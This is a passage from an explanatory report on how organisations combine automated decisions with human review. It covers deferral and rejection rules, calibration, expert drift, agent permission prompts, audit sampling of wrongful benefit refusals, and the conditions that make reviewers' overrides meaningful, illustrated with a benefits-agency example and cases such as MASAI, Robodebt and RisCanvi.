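
The left-hand part counts the model's errors in the cases it keeps. The right-hand part counts the person's errors in the cases the model refers, plus a penalty for asking. Replacing the person's errors and the penalty with one constant gives the loss behind Chow's rule.

This loss is very hard to minimise directly. It changes only when a decision flips, so a small adjustment to the model usually leaves it as it was and gives the training procedure no direction to follow. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a surrogate loss, a smooth function that is easier to minimise and should lead to the same decisions. They treat referral as one more possible answer. For each application, the model divides a total of 1 between "grant", "refuse" and "refer", and the surrogate loss is:

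−log(share given to the right answer) − 1{*m* = *y*} × log(share given to "refer")

The negative logarithm of a share is zero when the share is 1 and grows as the share shrinks, so the first term penalises the model in every case for giving too little to the right answer. The second term penalises it for giving too little to "refer", but only in cases the person got right. When the person was wrong, the second term is zero, and any share the model gives to "refer" only reduces the share available for the right answer.

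Where the person was right, the two terms compete. Mozannar and Sontag prove what share each answer ends up with, given enough data and a flexible enough model. If the person has a probability *q* of being right, "refer" gets *q*/(1 + *q*), and every other answer gets its own probability divided by 1 + *q*. "Refer" therefore gets the largest share exactly when the person is more likely to be right than the model. Suppose an application has a 70 per cent chance of being eligible and officers decide such cases correctly 80 per cent of the time. The shares are 0.39 for "grant", 0.17 for "refuse" and 0.44 for "refer", so the case goes to an officer. If officers were right only 60 per cent of the time, the shares would be 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the system would grant the application without referring it.

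This version includes no penalty for asking the person, though Mozannar and Sontag also give a more general version that accepts any set of penalties. Designers can also give the first term less weight in cases the person got right, so that the model concentrates on cases the person got wrong.

The proof assumes a model that can represent any pattern, but real models come from a limited family. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* points out that this loss and several later ones lack a stronger guarantee, realizable *H*-consistency. With that guarantee, training would find an error-free model and referral rule if the chosen family *H* contained them. An agency with a simple model should therefore check the combined error rate on past cases rather than rely on the theorem.

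### Referrals at the benefits agency

Suppose the agency refers the 1,000 applications about which the model is least certain. The system would have decided 350 of them wrongly, more than a third of all its errors. Officers who decide these cases themselves get 20 per cent of them wrong, so referral removes 350 errors and adds 200, reducing the total from 1,000 to 850. Referring 1,000 applications at random would remove only 100 errors and add the same 200, raising the total to 1,100.

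At ten minutes a case, either choice takes about 167 hours. Referring the uncertain cases takes a tenth of the time that the more careful officers in the previous section spent reviewing all 10,000 applications, and it leaves slightly fewer errors than the 870 they left.

The agency could reduce errors further if it knew which cases its officers decide better than the model. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 uncertain cases involve conflicting income records, like the cleaner's. The model is wrong in 35 per cent of these, and officers are wrong in only 10 per cent because they can check the records. The other 400 involve households that share their money. The model and the officers are each wrong in 35 per cent of these, so referring them to officers gains nothing. Officers would prevent more errors by reviewing 400 cases outside the uncertain group instead, where the model is wrong in 15 per cent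 and officers in 5 per cent.

| Cases referred | System errors removed | Officers' errors added | All errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 at random | 100 | 200 | 1,100 |
| The 1,000 least certain | 350 | 200 | 850 |
| Only the 600 with conflicting records | 210 | 60 | 850 |
| Those 600 and the 400 outside the uncertain group | 270 | 80 | 810 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the model's uncertainty, which the agency can get from the model's scores. Using knowledge of the officers prevents another 40 errors, or avoids another 400 referrals, but that knowledge is much harder to get.

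### Confidence that does not match accuracy

All these rules depend on calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose *c* is 0.2 and the model reports 90 per cent confidence on each of 500 applications but is right on only 70 per cent of them. Chow's rule leaves them all with the system, which makes 150 errors. Referring them would have been equivalent to 100 errors.

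*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and it proposed a separate threshold for each answer. With separate thresholds, the benefits agency could require more confidence for a refusal than for a grant if re-examined cases showed that the model was overconfident in its refusals. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, calls the rule inappropriate when the confidence scores are estimated from data, as they nearly always are.

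A system's probability estimates need to be accurate only near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* notes that with *c* = 0.2, the system decides the case whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The paper uses this to train systems that never estimate the probabilities.

Learning to defer also requires an estimate of the person's accuracy. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) find a limit to this that better training cannot remove. The part of the system that assigns cases has to identify where the person is better than the model, which is impossible if the person's advantage comes from information the system doesn't have.

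Suppose 100 applicants have identical records in the system's data, and the system decides 80 of their cases correctly. Forty of them have a document that settles the matter, such as a letter of dismissal, and officers decide 95 per cent of those cases correctly. Officers are right in only 60 per cent of the other sixty cases, so their average across all 100 is 74 per cent. A system that has only this average to go on decides all 100 cases itself and makes 20 errors. Referring only the forty would reduce the errors to 14, but the system has no data showing which applicants have such a document.

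Nalisnick and colleagues add that the more a person knows, the finer the distinctions the referral model has to make. A model that could predict the person's judgement that closely would contain much of what the person knows, so there might be little reason left to ask the person. The agency's easiest solution is to add a question about documents to the application form, which gives the model the missing information. In an appeal, the applicant rather than the model selects the case, and she knows that she has the letter.

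### Changed populations and tired experts

A referral rule that worked last year may fail when different people apply. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) finds that a stricter confidence threshold makes the remaining decisions more accurate only if no band of less confident decisions is more accurate than the decisions above it. Whether this condition holds depends on why the system is uncertain. If it has few observations, for instance about a new customer, almost any measure of confidence works. If the world has changed, many old observations can make the system more confident than it should be.

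Doku used film ratings, training on earlier data and testing on later data. A confidence measure based on the number of past observations broke the expected pattern three times, as often as choosing cases at random. Measures based on disagreement between several models, or on how recent the data were, broke it once or twice. Doku also tried a common alternative, a classifier that learns to recognise "exceptional" cases from the model's past large errors. It ranked an exceptional case above an ordinary one 71 per cent of the time in the training data, but only 61 to 62 per cent of the time on new data, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

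Film ratings are very different from benefit claims, though Doku also used shopping and hospital data. The danger could arise at the agency if a large employer closed and hundreds of people with long, steady wage records applied at once. The system would have plenty of data on each of them, all of it out of date, and might refuse them with such high confidence that no officer would see their cases. A confidence check on last year's applications would not reveal the problem.

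Experts' performance can also change, even within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7 per cent in the early morning and 71.7 per cent in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that uses a person's recent record of right and wrong answers when deciding whether to refer the next case to them.

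They first tested it on an image-labelling task, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of three real people. It was 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points more accurate than a system that assumed the expert's accuracy was constant. When they replayed the same people's actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last could be due to chance. The system also did better in tests on chest X-rays and hate speech, but the experts in both were simulated, and the researchers had exaggerated the drift for the X-rays.

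Most of the gain on the images came from knowing how accuracy usually changes over a session. Withholding all feedback on the person's recent answers reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. An office might therefore get much of the benefit from a sensible timetable, without tracking each officer. Feedback helped more when someone departed from their usual pattern.

Mou and colleagues also identify two risks. An employer could use the records of correctness to monitor workers, and a system that takes over more cases whenever people tire reduces human oversight, including when the system is wrong. They recommend using the records only for the referral decision and letting experts override the system.

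### Limited staff and missing records

An agency usually has a fixed number of officers, so it can refer only some cases to them. In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) prove which policy is best when a system may consult a person in only a limited share of cases. The system should estimate how much each consultation would reduce the expected loss, start with the largest reductions, and stop when it reaches the limit or when asking no longer helps. If the agency had time for only 600 referrals, it should choose the cases with conflicting records, where each 100 referrals remove 25 errors. The 400 cases outside the uncertain group should come next, because each 100 referrals there remove 10 errors. The system should decide the shared-household cases itself, even if officers have time to spare.

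This calculation assumes that people are equally accurate however much work they have. Mou and colleagues describe other work from 2026, by Zhang and colleagues, that instead lets an expert's accuracy depend on accumulated workload. For example, suppose the agency refers 2,000 applications, including 550 that the system would get wrong, and the extra load raises the officers' error rate from 20 to 30 per cent. The officers then make 600 errors on those applications, which brings the total to 1,050, 50 more than if the agency had referred nothing.

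Referred cases also have to wait. One officer working on referrals for 30 hours a week would take more than five weeks to review 1,000 cases, and the cleaner's rent is due at the end of the month. The model's penalty for each referral should include this delay, which affects the applicant but does not appear in the agency's budget.

Learning to defer also requires the right answer and the person's answer for each past case, data that few organisations have. Once deferral is running, the agency sees officers' decisions only on the cases it refers, and it learns the right answers only if somebody re-examines those cases. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely refers cases cannot detect when a tired expert has recovered, and they suggest occasionally referring some to check. At the agency, every 100 random referrals would add about 10 errors on average, unless a second officer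 checked the cases in which the first disagreed with the system.

In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) try to train a system to defer to experts using few examples of each expert's answers. The system uses a few of an expert's past answers to predict which other cases that expert would get right, then adds those predictions to its training data. In the most extreme test, it had 20 labelled examples for each expert. Ramgolam and colleagues report that systems trained this way quickly approach the performance of systems that have all the true answers.

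However, the ten experts were artificial. In the tests with ten kinds of image, each expert recognised eight kinds perfectly and always gave a random wrong answer on the other two. Twenty examples can be enough to detect such a pattern, but they would reveal much less about an officer who is slightly too strict with young men and less careful at the end of the week. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, on the assumption that they tend to make similar mistakes, to reduce the number of examples needed from each person. This would help a model learn shared weaknesses, but not the differences between officers.

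### Unequal gains across groups

A referral rule can reduce errors overall but increase them for some people. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 least certain applications come from people who recently moved to the country. The system is wrong in 70 of these cases, while officers, who struggle with foreign documents, are wrong in 100. Among the other 800, referral cuts errors from 280 to 100. Total errors fall by 150, as in the table, but the newcomers face 30 more errors than if the system had decided their cases alone.

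To address this problem, Madras and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for differences between groups in the rates of false positives and false negatives. When they made the simulated human strongly biased, the system learned to refer the two groups at different rates, which offset some of the bias. In the test with the unreliable human, they also measured accuracy in four subgroups. The most accurate systems overall were also the most accurate for the subgroup that fared worst.

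These results are encouraging but again come from simulated people. Under this remedy, if officers treat newcomers badly, the system will send fewer newcomers to officers, so the people whom staff understand least will be the least likely to have a person decide their case. This may well produce fewer errors than referring them, but it does not correct the officers' weakness. An agency that sees this pattern in its referral rates should train the officers or hire people who can read the documents.

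### Using what each side knows

Deferral gives each case to either the person or the model. Pugnana and colleagues argue that this choice wastes information when each knows something the other does not. They prove it with a simple example in which a patient has one of four possible diagnoses. A machine that sees the patient's vital signs can narrow them down to two. A doctor who hears the patient's history can also narrow them down to two, but only one diagnosis fits both the vital signs and the history. Alone, the machine and the doctor are each right half the time. No rule for choosing between them can be expected to do better, but anyone with both pieces of information would always be right.

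Learning to ask, an alternative to learning to defer, uses two models. A standard model decides most cases from the ordinary data. An enriched model also uses the expert's input, which may be an opinion, a degree of certainty, a test result or a written report. The system consults the expert only where the enriched model is expected to do sufficiently better than the standard one. In the paper that proposed it, learning to ask outperformed learning to defer in experiments with synthetic and real expert data when the expert supplied more than just an answer.

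Rescoring the cleaner's case with a corrected income would fit this design well, though few real cases divide as neatly as the four diagnoses. The enriched model must also be trained on past cases in which experts supplied the same kind of information, so an agency that has never recorded why officers changed decisions can't train one.

Nalisnick and colleagues examined a standard method for combining a model's probabilities with a person's answer. The method assumes that the two make mistakes independently. They tested it on nearly 29,000 answers from 145 people about the content of images, and the best-calibrated model never produced the best combination. When a person and a model look at the same image and agree, the method counts the same evidence twice, which makes the combined result too confident.

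In another test, on skin lesions, the model used only the image, and a simulated human used only the patient's age, sex and the lesion's position. There, a better-calibrated model did improve their combined predictions. An officer's agreement with the score therefore adds little if the officer and the model both rely on the tax record, but a phone call to the employer adds a good deal.

### Evidence from breast screening

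Almost all the results so far come from past data and simulated experts. The best evidence from practice comes from a randomised trial of a simpler design, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which enrolled nearly 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in much of Europe. In the other group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the system marked suspicious areas in the higher-risk images.

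Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and made 44 per cent fewer readings. False alarms were about equally common, at 1.5 and 1.4 per cent. A screening method could find more slow-growing cancers and still miss dangerous ones, so the trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. This met the trial's test that AI-supported screening should be no worse, though the difference could be due to chance.

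MASAI supports the idea that a model can direct scarce expert attention to the right cases. It did not test full deferral, because a radiologist read every mammogram and the AI cleared no one by itself. The AI also did not estimate which radiologist would do well on which image. The trial cannot separate the effect of the risk score from that of the marks on the images. The marks may explain much of the increase in detection, since halving the number of readers would not be expected to increase detection on its own.

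In breast screening, biopsies and later diagnoses eventually show many of the mistakes, so researchers can measure whether the allocation worked. The benefits agency lacks this advantage because a person who is wrongly refused a benefit and gives up leaves no such record. The agency could copy the Swedish design by having one officer read every refusal and a second read only the riskiest, but it would still have to re-examine a sample to learn whether this helped.

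### AI agents that ask permission

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files, buying goods or sending messages for a user, may have to choose many times within a single task whether to act or ask first. An agent that asks permission for every action is tiresome to use, and people who receive dozens of harmless requests are likely to start approving them without reading. An agent can instead carry out routine actions and ask only about those that a fixed rule or a separate model flags, for instance because they delete data or spend money.

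For agents, the probability of a mistake matters less than how bad it would be and whether anyone could undo it. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that deleting a folder destroys work that would take 500 minutes to redo, an expected loss of 5 minutes. If answering a request takes the user one minute, then by Chow's reasoning the agent should ask. But as in learning to defer, the value of asking depends on how well the person answers. A user who catches 40 per cent of bad deletions saves 2 minutes on average, and one who catches 10 per cent saves half a minute, which is less than the minute spent answering.

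The user's accuracy on each request also depends on the other requests they see. Flagging fewer actions may make people read each request more carefully, but any harmful action the rule misses goes ahead without review. Developers can test for this by planting harmful actions in trial runs and counting how many the rule flags and how many of those the user stops. If the rule flags 80 per cent of the harmful actions and users stop 70 per cent of those, 44 of every 100 still go through.

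Unlike the benefits system, an agent asks the user who set the task. The user often knows whether an action fits that task, so asking them is more useful than asking a stranger. But the action may affect somebody else, such as a job applicant whose rejection the agent is about to send, and asking the user's permission gives that applicant no say.

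## Expert review after decisions have been made

Approval and deferral both leave an agency unsure how many mistakes it still makes. Officers who approve every case rarely learn which approvals were wrong, and nobody checks the cases that a deferral system decides on its own. The agency can find out by having experts review its past decisions.

### Deciding the case again

The agency selects a set of past cases. An expert decides each one again without seeing the system's score or decision, and someone then compares the two results. Where they differ, staff look for the cause, correct the case and fix whatever produced the mistake, such as a data feed that supplied an old tax record.

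Hiding the AI's output protects the expert from anchoring. An officer on live cases usually has to see the output at some point, and in Agudo and colleagues' experiments, seeing it removed most of the benefit of judging first. A reviewer of past cases can record a judgement without seeing the output and leave somebody else to compare the two. The EDPS describes a similar arrangement for live decisions, in which two people assess the same case at the same time without knowing each other's conclusions.

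If the agency gives its experts only refusals, they will know what the system decided in every case. To blind them to the decisions, the agency should mix refusals with grants and remove the scores, decision letters and officers' notes.

Reviewers also need new facts. An expert who sees only the cleaner's file, with a tax record that shows wages, may well refuse her again. The best evidence comes from US unemployment insurance. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* describes an audit of refused claims that began in 2001. Trained investigators reconstruct a random sample of claims with data they have verified, and for some facts they record both what the state had on file and what they found. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief from the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group for workers, reports that in 45 per cent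 of the wrongful refusals for insufficient past earnings in 2023, the state had followed its normal procedure and could not have detected the error that way. A second reading of the same file would probably have missed most of these errors.

But an expert who telephones an applicant will soon learn that the agency refused her. The US investigators know this from the start, since they examine only the state's reason for refusing the claim. An agency could gather new facts and still keep the review blind by having one person collect the evidence and another, who does not know the original outcome, decide the case. This would take more staff time.

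### Random and risk-based samples

In a random sample, every refusal has the same chance of selection. Suppose the benefits agency's experts review 400 of the 3,000 refusals and find that 80 are wrong. The estimated error rate is 20 per cent, and its margin of error is:

Margin of error = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the share of wrong decisions in the sample and *n* is the number of cases reviewed. With *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 400, the margin is 0.039, or about 4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 16 and 24 per cent, or 480 to 720 wrongful refusals. The figure 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95 per cent, which means that if the agency drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true rate. The formula assumes that the sample is a small share of all refusals. This one is more than an eighth, and correcting for that reduces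 the margin from 3.92 to 3.65 points.

Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many cases, so estimates for small groups are imprecise. If 20 of the 400 refusals concern people who recently moved to the country, and 4 of those are wrong, the rate is again 20 per cent but the margin is about 18 points. The agency could not tell whether its refusals of newcomers are wrong less often or much more often than its other refusals.

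The formula is unreliable when errors are rare. A specimen audit report from the U.S. Department of Labor gives an error rate of 0.76 per cent, plus or minus 1.48 points, from 131 cases, so the range extends below zero. If that rate reflects one wrong decision in 131, an exact calculation gives a range from 0.02 to about 4.2 per cent, so the true rate could be as high as about one in 24.

Before it sees any results, an agency should choose its sample size and the error rate it will tolerate. In *Human review*, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, expects organisations to document both, along with the sampling method.

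Risk-based sampling selects the cases most likely to be wrong. In the benefits example, 200 of the 500 refusals just below the threshold are wrongful, so experts who reviewed 400 of them would find about 160 errors, twice as many as in the random sample. But the 40 per cent error rate in that group does not apply to the other 2,500 refusals, none of which could be selected for review. This sample would therefore miss mistakes the system made with high confidence, like those that follow the closure of a large employer.

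The unemployment audit shows how concentrated errors can be. In about 7 per cent of refusals for insufficient earnings in 2023, the state had recalculated the claim without considering earnings from a different period. According to O'Rourke, 56 per cent of these refusals were wrong, compared with 11 per cent of all refusals for insufficient earnings. The group therefore contained more than a third of the wrongful refusals of this kind, and an auditor looking for errors should start there. But it took a random sample to discover the group's high error rate, and nearly two thirds of the errors were outside the group.

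The EDPS recommends representative sampling and closer scrutiny where risk is high or the system's confidence is low. An agency can do both if every refusal has a known chance of selection and the agency weights the results accordingly. Suppose experts review 200 of the 500 refusals near the threshold and 200 of the other 2,500. They would expect to find 80 errors near the threshold and 32 elsewhere. Scaled up to the full groups, this gives 200 + 400 = 600 wrongful refusals, or 20 per cent of the 3,000 refusals.

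| Which 400 refusals the experts review | Wrongful refusals found | Estimated rate among all refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 20%, ± 3.9 points |
| 400 of the 500 just below the threshold | 160 | None |
| 200 of those 500 and 200 of the other 2,500 | 112 | 20%, ± 4.4 points |

The mixed sample finds 40 per cent more errors than the random one and has only a slightly wider margin of error, so it is probably the best choice for an agency that wants to correct errors as well as count them.

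### Error rates in public benefits

Each year, the unemployment audit covers at least 150 cases of each of three kinds of refusal in every state. The table gives national figures. The interview figures come from the 2024 reporting round and the others from 2023.

| Ground for refusal | Wrongly refused | Share of these errors that normal procedure could not detect | Sampled claimants whom investigators did not interview |
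|---|---|---|---|
| Too little past work or pay | 11.3% | 45% | 56% |
| How the job ended | 11.1% | 21% | 50% |
| Other conditions, such as looking for work | 12.9% | 38% | 41% |

Each national error rate comes from more than 7,000 cases, so the margins of error are below one percentage point. State figures are much less certain. Georgia wrongly refused 35 per cent of claims in the first row, but its sample had only 146 cases, so the margin of error is about 8 percentage points.

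The missing interviews are a more serious weakness. The U.S. Department of Labor considers bias from missing responses insignificant because investigators can use several sources, but it concedes that response rates are lower for refused claims than for paid ones. Payroll records may well settle how much someone earned, but they are much less useful when a worker and an employer disagree about why she left.

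A second American programme, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poorer households buy food, audits payments and refusals separately. The federal agriculture department put SNAP's payment error rate for the fiscal year 2025 at 10.62 per cent (USDA, 2026). This counts both overpayments and underpayments, which came to $10.1 billion. According to FOX 5 NY's news article *USDA*, states review a total of about 50,000 household files a year, and the department then reviews about half of those again to check the states' reviews, a step many organisations leave out.

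The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) lists much higher error rates for refusals and closures, with a national rate of 43.81 per cent in fiscal year 2024 and state rates from 7.07 per cent in South Dakota to 82.30 per cent in Georgia. These rates include more than wrongful refusals. According to the New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* (2026), a case counts as an error if the notice was unclear or did not match the file, even when the refusal was correct. New Mexico's reviewers found errors in 139 of 811 refusals and closures, or 17 per cent. Faulty notices accounted for 22 per cent of those errors, and some of the rest were late decisions.

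None of these published rates separates automated decisions from caseworkers' decisions, so readers cannot tell from them whether automation helps. The rates do show that an organisation can measure its wrongful refusals regularly.

The errors an audit counts can also affect how staff decide. Under a recent law, states with a SNAP payment error rate of 6 per cent or more will have to cover 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the cost of benefits, in most cases as early as October 2027. The payment error rate covers only households that receive benefits. A state could therefore lower its rate by demanding more proof from applicants whose eligibility is in doubt, and eligible people who gave up or failed to produce the proof would not raise it.

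### Errors that appeals do not reach

Appeals depend on people who know that something is wrong and have a reason to say so. In New Mexico, reviewers also examined 1,016 households receiving SNAP and found errors in 224 cases. The state had paid too much to 188 households, should have paid nothing to another 10, and had paid too little to 26. Nearly nine in ten errors therefore favoured the household. At the benefits agency, a random sample of 400 grants would contain about 23 wrongful ones, giving an estimated rate of 5.7 per cent with a margin of error of 2.3 percentage points.

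A random sample also includes people who lost out and never complained. In 15 of the New Mexico cases, the agency had sent the notice to the wrong address. Those households may not have known there was a decision to appeal.

Patterns are also easier to see across many cases. In most US states, people who earned too little in the usual reference period can qualify on more recent earnings. O'Rourke cites a federal finding that only 39 per cent of the people refused for insufficient earnings in those states received a decision on this second test. In California, the 2023 audit found errors in 97 per cent of such refusals. Nearly three quarters of these errors concerned the second test and did not affect the outcome, because the applicant was ineligible anyway. A single appeal might reveal that the state had skipped a step for one person, but not that it was doing so routinely.

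Suppose the benefits agency's experts trace 40 of the 80 wrongful refusals in their random sample to out-of-date tax records. About half of all 600 wrongful refusals probably have the same cause, so the agency should repair the data feed and look for the other refusals that resulted from outdated records. Somebody has to be responsible for this. In New Mexico, the reviewers send each error to the office that made it, and the county director must respond in writing within ten days. Working groups that include managers, trainers and computer support staff then look into common errors.

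### Late corrections and uncertain answers

The experts can correct the 80 errors they find in the random sample, but the other 520 or so remain, probably including the cleaner's. The EDPS objects that sampling finds harm only after it has happened and gives people outside the sample no redress. Even people in the sample may not be paid. O'Rourke reports that Georgia could not pay more than a quarter of the claims that the audit found had been wrongly refused for insufficient earnings, probably because state rules had made the decisions final.

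The calculations so far also assume that the experts are always right. Suppose they misjudge 5 per cent of cases in each direction. In the sample of 400, they would identify 76 of the 80 wrongful refusals but also mark 16 of the 320 correct refusals as wrong. They would report 92 errors, or 23 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent. The margin of error does not allow for this, and a larger sample would narrow the margin without correcting the overestimate.

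The agency can estimate the size of the problem by having a second expert decide the same cases blind. If the two experts made mistakes independently, they would disagree in about 38 of the 400 cases, and a panel could settle those. But two experts who misunderstand a rule in the same way will agree, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that they are right. Where the rules leave room for judgement, the agency should report disputed cases separately instead of marking each one right or wrong.

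Lending and hiring decisions are harder to review than benefit decisions because they depend on predictions about the applicant. Eligibility for a benefit depends largely on existing facts, such as whether a job has ended. Whether a lender was right to refuse a loan depends on whether the applicant would have repaid it, which nobody finds out. An expert who rereads the application can only make another prediction, perhaps with the same biases as the model. The most direct way to learn more is to lend to a small random group of applicants whom the system would refuse, and see how many repay. This costs money and leaves some borrowers with debts they cannot manage, so a lender would have to keep the group small and exclude the riskiest applicants, and it would learn nothing about those it excluded.

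### Corrections as training data

An organisation that has paid experts to correct several hundred decisions will want to retrain its model on them. This often makes sense. In the last example, the experts' answers are wrong in 20 of the 400 cases, while the system's were wrong in 80. But the ICO warns that reviewers can corrupt an AI system and introduce new errors, though it gives no measurement of how often this happens.

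The danger is greatest when mistakes follow a pattern. A reviewer who distrusts foreign documents may wrongly uphold a few refusals in one sample. If the model is then trained on those answers, it can repeat the same error across all 10,000 applications.

Training a model on a correct decision can introduce an error if the record behind that decision is wrong. The expert finds that the cleaner is eligible, but her file still shows her old wages. Staff need to correct the income figure before they add the new decision to the training data, or the model will learn that people with a steady income can qualify. If the outdated record was the only fault, the model may not need retraining.

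If experts review only refusals, every change they make turns a refusal into a grant, so a model trained on those changes is likely to become more lenient. Suppose this has the same effect as the lower threshold in the first section, which cut wrongful refusals to 400 but raised total errors to 1,100. The next audit of refusals would show an error rate of 16 per cent (400 of 2,500 cases) instead of 20, and the agency would conclude that the system had improved.

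To catch this, the agency should test the retrained model on a new random sample of grants and refusals that were not in its training data. The ICO also expects organisations to log what reviewers changed and why, and to be able to review a reviewer's decisions again if that reviewer proves unreliable. If a model has already been trained on those decisions, the agency would also need to know which training examples to remove.

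## When human review is real and when it is a formality

An agency can use its log to trace unreliable reviewers and to see how often its officers disagree with the system. Suppose one officer has approved 990 of the last 1,000 refusals she checked, and the agency's audit found that about one refusal in five is wrong. She has probably let through at least 190 mistakes. Without the audit, nobody could tell from the log whether she is careless or the system is excellent. The log also does not show whether she had any chance of catching the mistakes.

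### What a reviewer needs

*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), describes what organisations should give the people who check an algorithm's outputs. Reviewers need authority to change the outcome, competence to judge it, information beyond the score, enough time, and freedom to disagree without fear of punishment. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, gives a similar list and adds that reviewers must have intentions that suit the role, such as wanting the decisions to be fair.

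A reviewer can have formal authority to change a decision and still be unable to use it. In one of AP's examples, a manager receives an alert from a monitoring system that an employee is underperforming. The manager immediately sees that the alert concerns the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to change it. In other cases, the authority is missing. When the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

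A competent reviewer needs some understanding of the system. AP points out that reviewers who don't know how an algorithm reaches its results would have to redo the whole assessment to check a single result. In the Basque Country, police and judges use a tool called EPV-R to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner. The EDPS cites reports that many of these users lacked the training to interpret its scores and that some followed its recommendations uncritically.

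Even a competent reviewer will usually agree with the system if she sees only what the system saw. In AP's example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, but the reviewer can see that he had a dentist's appointment that day. In the cleaner's case, the officer would need permission to ask for the letter of dismissal. AP cautions that such requests can burden people, so reviewers also need training in when to make them.

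Lack of time and fear of punishment often come from the same managers. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with the incomes people had reported to the social security agency and sent debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because the number of notices counted for more than accuracy under their performance targets.

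Poland's job centres had almost all of these problems. Between 2014 and 2019, they used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much support each person got. Advisers could change the category but rarely did. They had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. According to AP, a handbook also told advisers that the system would record every change. One adviser recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it".

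These conditions depend on one another, as a simple formula shows:

Share of errors corrected = share noticed × share of those confirmed × share of those the officer dares to change

Suppose the benefits officers notice 60 per cent of the 600 wrongful refusals, have time to confirm half of those, and change 80 per cent of the ones they confirm. They correct 144 refusals. If managers punish overrides and officers change only 10 per cent of the refusals they confirm, they correct 18. Training that raised the share they notice from 60 to 90 per cent would increase that total only to 27. An agency should therefore find out which condition is weakest before paying for more training on automation bias.

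### Override rates in working systems

Few override rates seem to have been published, and even fewer figures on how long reviewers spend on each case. AP quotes research on content moderators at a large social network, who typically had "only a few seconds" for each item an algorithm had flagged.

One of the few figures on how often people override an algorithm comes from RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia, Spain, have used since 2009 to estimate inmates' risk of reoffending. Staff interview the inmate and enter up to 43 factors, and the system rates the risk as low, medium or high. About a hundred staff known as validators then decide whether the rating fits. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes an unaudited estimate by Jordi Camps, a Catalan justice official, that the validators' decision matches the algorithm's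 "in 95% of cases, if not more".

Validators who accept the score are not necessarily rubber-stamping it. Psychologists and social workers have already made many of the judgements that go into the score, so a validator who accepts it is partly agreeing with colleagues. The tool may also be about as accurate as the staff, since Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied it, describes it as comparable to human experts. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024), participants first predicted from case details whether someone would return to prison, then revised their answers after seeing a score from a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. The score made every group slightly more accurate, including professionals who use RisCanvi at work. Those professionals valued it for double-checking difficult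 cases but did not want a fully automated system.

There are also reasons for concern. Portela and colleagues found that participants moved their predictions towards the algorithm's. Castillo Ocaranza also describes RisCanvi as more lenient than the experts. If the experts would otherwise be stricter and yet agree with it 95 per cent of the time, the score is probably changing some of their decisions. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, cite an external audit from 2024, which found that RisCanvi failed to identify many people who went on to reoffend, and that its rate of false alarms differed significantly between Spanish nationals and foreigners. Staff who change one rating in twenty can correct only a small part of such faults. (Camps was speaking several years before the audit, so the agreement rate may have changed.)

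*El Estado algorítmico*, a Spanish legal study, goes further and concludes that the EU's duty of human oversight is ineffective in practice. It covers RisCanvi as well as VioGén, a police system for assessing risk to victims of domestic violence. The study draws on legal sources, technical assessments and institutional documents, which can reveal weaknesses in a procedure but not how carefully a validator read a particular file.

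The benefits example shows why the override rate is a poor measure of review. Suppose two teams of officers each override 3 per cent of the system's 10,000 outputs. The first team investigates conflicting records, and 250 of its 300 overrides are right, which reduces the errors from 1,000 to 800. The second team picks its 300 cases at random, so only about 30 of its overrides are right, and the errors rise to about 1,240. A perfect team would override 10 per cent of the outputs, or 1 per cent if the system were right 99 times in 100.

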